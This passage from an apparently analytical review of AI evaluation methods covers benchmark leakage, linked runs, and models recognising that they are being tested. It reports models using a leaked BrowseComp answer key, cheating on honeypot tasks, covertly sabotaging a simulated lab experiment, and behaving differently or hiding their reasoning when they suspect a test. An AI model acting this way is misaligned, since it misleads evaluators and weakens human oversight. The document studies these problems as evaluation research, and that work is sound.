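
A wrong record can still lower an agent's results after the agent collects new evidence. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra received eight recorded trials of machine-learning set-ups, ran three new trials and submitted its best choice. Its final score was 0.618 with correct records and 0.359 with the recorded scores swapped. A random search that started with the same wrong records scored 0.443. If a scoring error in one test enters an agent's memory, it could therefore lower the agent's results in the next.

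### Test questions in the training data

Once someone publishes a test or saves its runs as training data, later models can learn it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence of this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a benchmark question with some solved examples and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these had been in the input.

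ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. ERNIE also copied a spelling mistake. Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark entries, counting every reproduced question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced questions counted as wrong |
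|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last on the adjusted average. That average does not estimate ability, because a model might have solved some of the reproduced questions without having seen them. On HumanEval, the adjustment takes ERNIE from 100% to 3.66%, which is surely too low. The method can also miss questions that a model has seen but does not write out. Measuring how much of ERNIE's lead reflects ability would require new questions.

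Leaked questions raise the scores of some models but not others. Zhu looked for this kind of interaction in the linking benchmarks.

Developers can remove test material before training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a search for questions from 30 benchmarks in the data for the later stages of training. The developers removed 20,671 samples, only about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The search also used a language model to check likely matches, because simple text matching would have missed paraphrases and translations.

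### Resetting, modelling and grouping

An evaluator can handle linked runs by removing the link, estimating its effect, or counting the linked runs as one unit. For the agent that stores its solution, 100 sequences of three runs would give these results on average.

| Remedy | What the evaluator counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting before every run | 300 separate runs | 50% succeed from a fresh start |
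| Modelling the link | 300 linked runs | 50% succeed without a stored solution, 100% with one |
| Grouping | 100 sequences | All three runs succeed in 50% of sequences |

All three sets of results are correct, but they answer different questions.

Resetting is the simplest remedy when the evaluator controls everything that could carry information from one test to the next. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), for example, starts every episode with a new agent session and a newly built environment. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* recommends setting up runs so that agents can't see earlier work, instead of telling them not to look at it. It also recommends checking the agent's software for stored state after every run. Resetting can't remove test material from a model's weights, so if a model was trained on the test questions, the evaluator needs new questions or a model trained without the old ones.

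Modelling keeps each run as an observation but allows for the dependence between runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how strongly failures in nearby runs went together, for 19 combinations of agent and test condition. It then calculated the design effect, the factor by which these links increase the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ

Here n is the number of runs, ρₖ is the correlation between failures k runs apart, and the sum covers k from 1 to 10. The largest value was 1.15. At that value, 1,000 runs give about as much information as 870 independent ones, and the margins of error should be about 7% wider.

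This correction suits weak links that leave the success rate unchanged on average. It would not help with the stored solution, where the success rate rises from run to run. There, the evaluator would have to record whether a solution was in memory and estimate separate success rates with and without it. An evaluator who does not know what the agent has stored may model the link incorrectly.

Grouping works without a theory of how one run affects another, as long as the groups are separate. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to copies of an agent that interact in groups of eight. Its main tests compare whole runs, so ten runs provide ten units instead of 80. The drawback is a smaller sample. In the replay by Casheekar and Tangirala, grouping turned 400 runs into 200 pairs, and run A still changed run B in 150 of them.

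### When the reset agent is not the deployed agent

Resetting the agent's memory keeps one test from affecting the next, but people may use the agent with months of notes and saved files. Mahran points out that an evaluator can define the test subject as the bare model or as the whole deployed system, including its scaffold and tools. Stored memory is just more input to the bare model, but it is part of the deployed system, so erasing it means testing a different configuration.

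A fresh agent may do worse than one with accumulated memory because it lacks useful records, or better because it has no outdated or wrong ones. In either case, its score describes the first day of use. When an agent is meant to carry its memory from session to session, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating the continuing stream of sessions as one unit.

An evaluator can also save a realistic memory and start every run from an identical copy of it, in a fresh environment. The runs are then separate trials of an agent with that history. Repeating them with several saved memories, built from different users' records and in different orders, would show how much the result depends on the history. An empty memory is a reasonable common starting point for comparing base models, but an evaluator making a claim about how an assistant behaves after six months of use needs to test the assistant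 with six months of memory.

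## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

An agent may notice that it is in a test even if the evaluator gives it a realistic memory and a fresh environment. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether or not the model says so.

Test recognition is harder to deal with than ordinary sensitivity to prompts. An evaluator can average over many wordings, but if every version looks like a test, the average still covers only behaviour in tests. There is also no particular reason to expect a change of wording to favour the model, whereas a model that recognises a test may work out what the evaluator is looking for. The direction of the shift then depends on what the test measures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, deliberately do badly to hide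 an ability, or misbehave because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. The first two make a model look safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, compare a model's behaviour on the same tasks in two kinds of setting. P_T is the rate of some behaviour in settings that look like tests, and P_D is its rate in settings like real use. The Evaluation Differential is

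ED = P_T − P_D

Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model can have a negative differential for deception and a positive one for coding. To compare behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide each differential by the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Scoring must work the same way in both settings, or a difference in scoring could be mistaken for a difference in behaviour.

Under the definition, a gap counts as a differential whether it comes from the format of the prompts or from the model recognising a test, so measuring a differential is not enough to identify its cause.

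An average over both kinds of setting cannot show how much a model's behaviour differs between them. To prove this, Vishwarupe and colleagues describe two models and an evaluator who draws half of the runs from each kind of setting.

| | Rate in tests | Rate in real use | Average | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | +100 points |
| Model 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The averages are equal, so an evaluator who reports only the average cannot separate the models, however many runs they do. The evaluator can easily fix this by reporting the two conditions separately, since both have been run. Most benchmarks have a worse problem because they cover only settings that look like tests. They would distinguish Model 1 from Model 2, but not from a model that shows the behaviour 100% of the time everywhere. Adding more benchmarks to a combined score does not help if all of them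 look like tests.

### Which claims survive

Suppose a model schemes, meaning that it secretly works against its instructions, in 5% of test runs. Its developer claims that the rate in real use is at most 10%. If other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, then

P_D = P_T − ED = 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25

The model passes the test, but its rate in use is two and a half times the limit. These numbers are illustrative. A claim that the rate in use is at most τ fails whenever ED < P_T − τ. Here, that means any differential below −5 points, so the claim would also have failed with much less suppression.

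How much a differential matters depends on the type of claim.

| Type of claim | Example | What remains if behaviour differs between tests and use |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can do this | The claim holds for the test conditions but gives no rate for real use |
| Bound | The model does this no more often in use than in tests | The claim holds if evidence shows that ED is zero or positive |
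| Prevalence | The model does this 5% of the time | The figure becomes an upper or lower limit if the direction of ED is known |
| Threshold | The model does this at most 10% of the time | The claim fails if ED is below P_T − τ |

An evaluator can defend a threshold claim with only an estimated range for the differential (ED). If replays in several realistic settings put ED between −4 and +2 points, a test rate of 5% implies a rate in use between 3% and 9%, which is under the limit. If there is no estimate of ED, Vishwarupe and colleagues classify the claim as undetermined.

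A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also a threshold claim. The comparison with a reference model in the EU's Code of Practice could therefore make a new model appear less capable than it is, if the new model recognises capability tests and holds back while the reference model does not.

### How often models recognise tests

Li and colleagues from LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen evaluation transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family.

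GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when they asked about the origin of the same transcripts. Evaluation awareness is therefore itself sensitive to the protocol, and the team chose the best set of questions for each model separately.

Direct questions show whether a model can recognise a test when someone raises the subject, but not whether it would think of this unprompted. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test is one way to find out. By this measure, awareness often looks rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

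Researchers with access to a model's internals find more signs of test recognition. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of it in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a breakdown for single conversation turns in the company's behavioural tests.

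| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated only | 0.8% |
| Internal signs and stated | 0.3% |

The model showed clear internal signs of recognising a test in 6.8% of turns, but mentioned a test in only about one in 23 of these, or 0.3% of all turns. A fall in stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that recognition has fallen. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, quotes Anthropic as saying that stated awareness had improved since Opus 4.5, but the new model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Models may also be getting better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best models the company has tested at controlling visible reasoning, and treats this as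 weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Models from several developers increasingly recognise tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that internal recognition rose steadily with size across 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

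Anthropic's latest figures combine a model's recognition of a test with the effect on its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 or more means that internal readings link the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed or in which direction, so the 43% could consist mainly of trivial choices, or of cases where the model decided not to do something harmful.

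### The BrowseComp case

In the best-documented case from a capability test, the model found a new way to reach the answer because it recognised the test. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a March 2026 report from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that a question was unusually specific and combined many conditions, as benchmark questions do. The model guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

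Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that an improved method for detecting cheating flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The model still solved 8 of the 11, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Some of the flagged solutions may not have involved recognising the benchmark, so the detected cases of recognition inflated the score by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

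Vishwarupe and colleagues class the result as a valid existence claim, but say it is weaker as a claim about real use. Where the model took the right answer from a key, however, the result is not evidence that it could have found the fact by research, so even the existence claim has to name the ability that the model used. The case also shows a positive differential, because real users' questions have no answer key to find.

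### Experiments that raise or lower awareness

Observed rates of recognition cannot show whether recognition changes behaviour. For that, researchers have to change the awareness and keep the task the same.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a form of training meant to stop models from scheming. The training reduced covert behaviour, but it also made the models reason more often about whether they were in a test, so the researchers altered this reasoning directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert behaviour became more common when they removed awareness of being tested and less common when they added it.

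Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models noticing the tests, though Vishwarupe and colleagues do not conclude that the training failed. If real use resembles the condition without test awareness, the rate in real use will be closer to the higher figure, but real use differs from a scheming test in many other ways. The experiment shows the direction of the effect in these tests, but not its size in real use.

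A simpler experiment, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), changes only the prompt. It adds the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

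The line lowered the log-odds of cheating by about 1.9 for Fable 5.2 and 0.2 for Fable 5.1. Its effect therefore depended on the model (an interaction), even though both models came from the same developer and were released a few months apart. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Despite its low cheating rate on honeypots, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

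When an experiment edits a model's reasoning, the model may notice the edit. The UK AI Security Institute inserted text into models' earlier replies. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected insertions that went against its preferences in 9% to 35% of cases, with no false positives. Models also often drifted back to their usual behaviour without mentioning the inserted text. An inserted remark about a test may therefore have less effect than the same remark generated by the model itself.

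### Stated awareness and refusals in 32,170 runs

The contrary evidence comes mostly from studies of refusals. In *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) collected 32,170 runs in three experiments to find out whether test-like prompts change refusals and whether the models' remarks about tests explain any change.

Jonnalagadda's experiment used prompts that Apollo Research had already labelled as coming from evaluations or from real use. Six models from four developers refused the evaluation prompts more often, by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points, and the difference remained significant for five of them after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the labels were not assigned at random. The evaluation prompts may contain more harmful requests, which a model would refuse more often even if it didn't recognise the test.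 Jonnalagadda accepts that the design cannot separate recognition from differences in topic and format.

A second approach keeps the request the same. Jonnalagadda added a note to the system prompt saying that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the answers and compare them with behaviour in deployment. Two of the six models reacted, one by refusing more often and the other by refusing less often. The table gives the change in refusals in percentage points.

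| Prompts | Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts where the note did not change whether the model mentioned a test | +21.7 | −33.9 |
| Alignment prompts, second experiment | +5.7 | −6.0 |
| Alignment prompts, third experiment | +5.4 | −6.7 |

Qwen's interval in the second experiment includes zero, but the effect is in the same direction each time. The other four models showed no clear change. An evaluator who averaged Qwen and Opus would conclude that the note makes almost no difference.

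The first row is the strongest evidence against relying on models' remarks about tests. The largest shifts occurred on prompts where the note had not changed those remarks, so a monitor that searched the reasoning for such remarks would have missed the shifts.

Jonnalagadda at first found that, in 63 pairs of runs on safety prompts, the note raised Qwen's refusals by 22.2 points more where it also led the model to mention a test than where it did not. A repeat with 100 pairs on new prompts, planned in advance, found a difference of −1.7 points, with an interval from −17.5 to +13.9. The repeat did not reproduce the original finding, but the interval is too wide to exclude a moderate effect.

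The third experiment tested the note's three statements separately. No single statement had a detectable effect on refusals, but their separate effects added up to roughly the effect of the whole note. The statement that this was an evaluation made Qwen mention a test 13 times as often, while no single statement made Opus mention tests more often than usual.

These results agree with an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), which Jonnalagadda summarises. They inserted or removed remarks about tests in the reasoning of eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. Inserting remarks had almost no effect, and removing them had a small one.

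A case study of sabotage, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result with far fewer runs. It placed models in a simulated AI laboratory where they could interfere with an experiment they had objected to. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference far too small to show an effect. Gemini was also the model that most often suspected a test and the only one to sabotage covertly more than once, so Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that it recognised the test in the other runs without saying so.

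Developers also report that recognising a test has small effects on some models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by examining the model's internals. However, it saw "only modest behavioral effects".

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert behaviour in scenarios built to provoke it, while Knecht and colleagues used standard benchmarks and smaller open models. Recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it may also be abilities that vary independently, as Nayan and colleagues concluded in work cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The rate at which a model recognises tests is therefore no substitute for a measured difference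 in its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, likewise says that anyone making a safety claim should specify which kind of awareness they measured.

### What the model thinks the test is for

Much of the disagreement may come from treating "this is a test" as a single belief. A model has a reason to comply if it thinks the test is about following instructions, but a reason to refuse if it thinks the test is about safety.

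*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined this in Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. The researchers then inserted one of these interpretations into runs where the model had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction.

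OpenAI has found the same pattern in agents. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. The tests made all six models look less safe than they were in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

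Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This could also explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2 in peralice's experiment, because peralice used that line to tell the agent both that this was a benchmark and that it measured the agent's behaviour.

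Evaluators therefore have to measure, for each test, whether recognition makes a model look safer or less safe. An evaluator who assumed that it always makes models look safer would have corrected OpenAI's results in the wrong direction.

### Can realistic tests or real conversations fill the gap?

An evaluator needs results from real use, or something very close to it, to estimate a differential. Evaluators can make a test more realistic, but it is difficult to know when it is realistic enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest asking people to guess which samples come from tests. If people can tell, the samples differ visibly, but even if they can't, a model may still detect details that they overlook.

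Another approach, which Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed in 2025, is to remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the new model write it instead. This works before the new model is released. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation still affects how realistic it seems to the tested model, because it carries the original model's style. All the models they tested scored conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the original model explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and replacing up to nine of the last messages left that share between 8.4% and 11.3%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

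Replaying conversations also works less well for agents. An agent's new action changes what happens next, so evaluators have to simulate the consequences, whereas a new chat reply can be assessed on its own.

Hsu and Arnesen avoided simulation by comparing test results with decisions that agents had made in real use. This comes closest to measuring the differential, but the two sets of decisions have to be equally difficult, or the gap will partly reflect the difference in difficulty. It also requires data that only the developer holds. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to dispute what developers count as real use, because developers could otherwise choose a definition that suits their claims. Real use also varies, so the result depends on how much weight each kind of use receives.

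Some tests have no counterpart in real use. For example, logs of ordinary work may contain no case in which a company overrides an agent's objections and leaves it free to sabotage the experiment, and a competition problem has no real-use version to compare it with. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat claims about real use based on such tests as undetermined, no matter how many runs the evaluator adds.

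Developers could instead try to make models worse at recognising tests. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about specific tests and monitoring methods from training data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may act more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention a test. This suggests that filtering could matter, but Cam's arguments are mainly conceptual, and the experiments are still under way.

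### What remains without the missing condition

The rate of recognition can sometimes limit how wrong a test result is. Let r be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, a the rate of bad behaviour in those runs and b the rate in the others. Then

P_T = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Because a cannot be negative, b is at most P_T / (1 − r). If the test rate is 5% and the model recognises the test in 29% of runs, the rate in the other runs is at most 7.0%, even if the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test. With recognition in 43% of runs, the limit is 8.8%. For the rate in the other runs to reach 25%, as in the earlier example, the model would have to recognise the test in at least 80% of runs.

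This helps explain why a moderate rate of test recognition need not invalidate an evaluation. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview recognised the test in about 29% of transcripts, and Anthropic considered this low enough, together with other evidence, to understand the model's behaviour reasonably fully.

The limit applies to real use only if runs without recognition resemble real use, the detector finds nearly every case of recognition, stated or unstated, and the tasks the model recognises do not differ systematically from the rest. Jonnalagadda's results are a reason for caution, since the largest changes in refusals came with no change in what the models said.

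*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model said too often that it was being tested. That was a reasonable response to good behaviour in the tests, since the model might not have behaved as well in use. Bad behaviour would have been easier to report. For example, Gemini's covert sabotage in 11 of 20 runs shows that it will sometimes sabotage work under the test's conditions, whether or not it suspected a test, although this result can't be used to estimate how often it would do so in real laboratories.

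## Does contextuality remain after direct influences are allowed for?

Wording, question order, memory and signs that it is being tested can all change how often a model gives a particular answer. Answers are contextual if no joint description fits them even after an analyst allows for these direct influences. Several groups have reported contextuality in language models since 2024, but none of their experiments establishes it for answers that a model actually gave to questions asked together. The audits that recorded such answers found no contextuality, but the answers varied so little that the audits had little chance of finding any.

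### BERT and three sentences that contradict each other

The largest test by far comes from Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*. They used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. Each case has two nouns and three adjectives. For an apple and a strawberry, BERT filled the blank in three separate sentences:

1. The ___ is red and the same one is round.
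2. The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
3. The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

The adjectives act as the questions ("Which one is red?"), and each sentence is a measurement context that covers two of them. Lo and colleagues took the words from Simple English Wikipedia. They gave each of 866,108 noun pairs five common adjectives, which can fill the three places in 60 ways, for a total of 51,966,480 cases. Because each noun pair appears in 60 cases, the cases are far from independent.

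Lo and colleagues read the probability that BERT assigned to each noun, rather than sampling answers, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. These probabilities cover only the first question in each sentence, because the words "the same one" or "the other one" fix the answer to the second. The two answers therefore always agree in the first two contexts and always disagree in the third. The three sentences cannot all be true of the same apple and strawberry, whatever probabilities BERT assigns, because the red one would have to be round, the round one sweet, and the sweet one not red.

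Every case therefore starts with a contextual fraction of 1, and only direct influence can make it noncontextual. Lo and colleagues allowed for direct influence in two ways. Let p be the probability of the first noun in a sentence.

- The corrected sheaf-theoretic test uses the signalling fraction, the smallest share of the results that an analyst must set aside for the remaining marginals to agree. With three contexts, the contextual fraction has to exceed six times the signalling fraction. The signalling fraction here is the largest of the three values of |2p − 1|, so a case is contextual only if all three probabilities lie between 41.7% and 58.3%.
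- Contextuality-by-Default uses the cyclic criterion. The wording fixes s_odd at 3, so a case is contextual whenever Δ, the total shift in the average answers, is below 2.

The invented cases below show how far apart the two tests are.

| Chance of the first noun in sentences 1, 2 and 3 | Signalling fraction | Δ | Sheaf-theoretic test | Contextuality-by-Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | Contextual | Contextual |
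| 55%, 45%, 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 | Contextual | Contextual |
| 99%, 98%, 97% | 0.98 | 1.96 | Not contextual | Contextual |
| 99%, 90%, 99% | 0.98 | 2.32 | Not contextual | Not contextual |

In the third row, BERT almost always picks the apple. In sentence 1 this makes the apple red, but in sentence 3 it makes the apple sweet and therefore the strawberry red. The answer about "red" shifts almost completely between the two sentences, which adds nearly 2 to Δ. A shift of exactly 2 would account for the whole contradiction, so whether the case counts as contextual depends on tiny differences in probability. When BERT strongly favors the same noun in all three sentences, the case is contextual if the other noun's probability in sentence 2 (2% here) is smaller than its probabilities in the other two sentences combined (1% + 3%).

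Most of the real cases lie near this boundary, with a signalling fraction near 1 and Δ near 2, which is why the two tests give such different counts. By the sheaf-theoretic test, 77,118 cases (0.148%) were contextual, compared with 36,938,948 (71.1%) by Contextuality-by-Default. One sampled case, with the nouns "series" and "sheep", had a signalling fraction of 1.000 and a Δ of 1.999, so it was contextual only by Contextuality-by-Default.

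Neither percentage is surprising. Three probabilities chosen at random between 0 and 1 would count as contextual 0.46% of the time under the sheaf-theoretic test and two-thirds of the time under the other test. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026) reports the same two-thirds for a different kind of random three-question loop, in which each answer is yes half the time and the correlations vary. Under the second test, three questions therefore usually count as contextual even when the numbers are arbitrary.

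Among the 1% of noun pairs with the most similar meanings, the shares rose to 0.50% and 81.83%. Similar nouns fit a sentence about equally well, so BERT's probabilities move towards 50%. A program that ignored the sentences and tossed a coin would score even higher on both tests. Lo and colleagues suggest that the counts differ because the two frameworks capture different aspects of contextuality. For an evaluator, both counts mainly reflect how uncertain BERT was about sentences into which the researchers had built a contradiction.

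### Pronoun choice in five models

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) used newer models and sampled real answers. A model had to choose "he" or "she" for a person of unstated gender, such as a mechanic who had finished a repair. In some prompts, an earlier sentence used "his" or "her" for someone else, such as the customer. That pronoun gives no information about the mechanic's gender.

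The team tested five open-weight models, with 7.6 to 22 billion parameters, on 360 sentence templates and collected at least 200 valid answers for each setting at a temperature of 0.5. Without an earlier sentence, four of the five models tended to follow human gender stereotypes. When an earlier sentence was added, the correlation with stereotypes disappeared in every model except Llama 3.1, which kept a weaker one after a masculine pronoun. In most models, the irrelevant pronoun predicted the answer better than any other feature the team examined. This is good evidence of direct influence, so a bias score from isolated sentences may not hold for the same sentences inside a longer text.

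For the contextuality analysis, Kumar and colleagues treated the two pronouns as two questions asked in both orders. They reported contextuality in the following shares of 180 template pairs.

| Model | Contextual pairs |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |

A pair counts as contextual here if it was contextual with either ordering of the answer options. The ordering made a large difference. For GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of pairs were contextual when the masculine option came first, but only 3% were when the feminine option came first.

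The criterion does subtract the shifts in the marginals, on the correct scale. The problem is the correlation from which it subtracts them. The team fixed the first pronoun instead of letting the model choose it, so they did not observe pairs of answers. Their published formula fills the gap by multiplying the two average answers. If the averages are a and b in one order and c and d in the other, the formula for contextuality becomes

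|ab − cd| − |a − c| − |b − d| > 0

This can never be true. Since ab − cd equals a(b − d) + d(a − c), and every average lies between −1 and 1, the first term is at most |a − c| + |b − d|. Multiplying the averages amounts to treating the answers within each order as independent, and independent answers always have a joint distribution. The reported 19% to 52% therefore cannot come from the formula as published.

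The data might still support a valid test. A model's choices without an earlier sentence show how often it would pick each first pronoun, and its choices on the other prompts show what it picks next. Together these give the full table of joint answers, as in Kang's audit.

A valid positive result could also come from a model repeating a pronoun more often in one order than in the other. Kumar and colleagues write that contextuality cannot come from simple repetition, which is true if the model repeats equally often in both orders. Suppose instead that a model picks each pronoun half the time on its first choice, then repeats it in 90% of runs in one order and 60% in the other. All the marginals stay at 50%, but the disagreement rate is 10% in one order and 40% in the other, so the results are contextual.

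### CHSH values above 2

Other studies use the CHSH sum from physics. This sum cannot exceed 2 if a joint distribution exists. In *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2025) asked models to interpret sentences with two ambiguous words. Eight runs gave sums from 1.2 to 2.8. The highest value came from only five trials, and the largest run, with 200 trials, gave 1.83. They cautioned that direct influence, rather than contextuality, could explain values above 2.

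A larger study, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026), in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, covered models from 0.6 billion parameters up to commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. A typical sentence placed a "bank" near a "bat". Four separate instances of a model interpreted both words, each under its own persona:

- A, a foreign surgeon
- A′, a bus driver
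- B, someone haunted by past mistakes
- B′, a sales representative

A second call then sorted each interpretation into one of two meanings. For most models, the team tested a grid of 27 combinations of three sampling settings (temperature, top-p and top-k), with ten trials at each point. The sum exceeded 2 at about 36% of the points. The share was 29% for the smallest Qwen3 model and 54% for Gemma 3 12B, but it did not rise steadily with model size, and no sampling setting moved the sum in the same direction for every model. The study does not correct for direct influences.

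This design has no direct influences to correct for, because the four instances share no information and each trial uses the same answer from B whether the analyst pairs it with A or with A′. Agostino's *Quantum Semantic Toolkit (QSTK)* includes example code with this structure, in which every trial yields an answer for all four personas. The evaluator therefore observes a joint distribution directly, and ordinary averages of the products cannot give a sum above 2.

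The high values come from the way the study calculates the correlations. In each trial, it scales the four products to a list of length 1, then squares each entry, averages the squares over trials and multiplies by 4. Squaring removes the minus signs, so full disagreement counts the same as full agreement. The four squares always add up to 1, which makes the four "correlations" add up to 4. The CHSH sum then simplifies to

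S = 4 − 2 E(AB′)

S is above 2 whenever E(AB′) is below 1, the average of the four values. Suppose A, A′ and B all take the first meaning of both words, while B′ takes the first meaning of "bank" and the second of "bat".

| Pair of personas | Ordinary correlation | Value from the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and B′ | 0 | 0 |
| A′ and B | 1 | 2 |
| A′ and B′ | 0 | 0 |
| CHSH sum | 2 | 4 |

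These four answers are fixed and not contextual, yet the formula gives the largest sum arithmetically possible. The formula also explains why the sums for every model peaked near 2. If the four pairs of personas behave alike, each value averages 1 and S averages 2, so chance will put many grid points above the limit.

*Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025) also reported that language models violate a CHSH-type inequality, using a test designed for people. Sienicki (2026) replied that such a calculation is not a Bell test, the physics experiment from which the inequality comes. The argument in physics requires the choice of questions to be independent of the system's hidden state. In the language-model version, the choice is part of the prompt, so it can change that state. The 2025 paper also described a CHSH sum of 4 as much stronger entanglement, but quantum theory allows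 at most about 2.83, so this result cannot be evidence of quantum behaviour in the usual sense.

### Four business decisions in a loop

In *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing*, Tuan (2026) recorded pairs of answers and applied the cyclic criterion to them. The audit used four yes/no questions about invented business cases: whether an action is permitted, whether it is risky, whether someone should escalate it, and whether the evidence for it is ready. The questions were arranged in a loop, and each of the four contexts covered two neighbouring questions.

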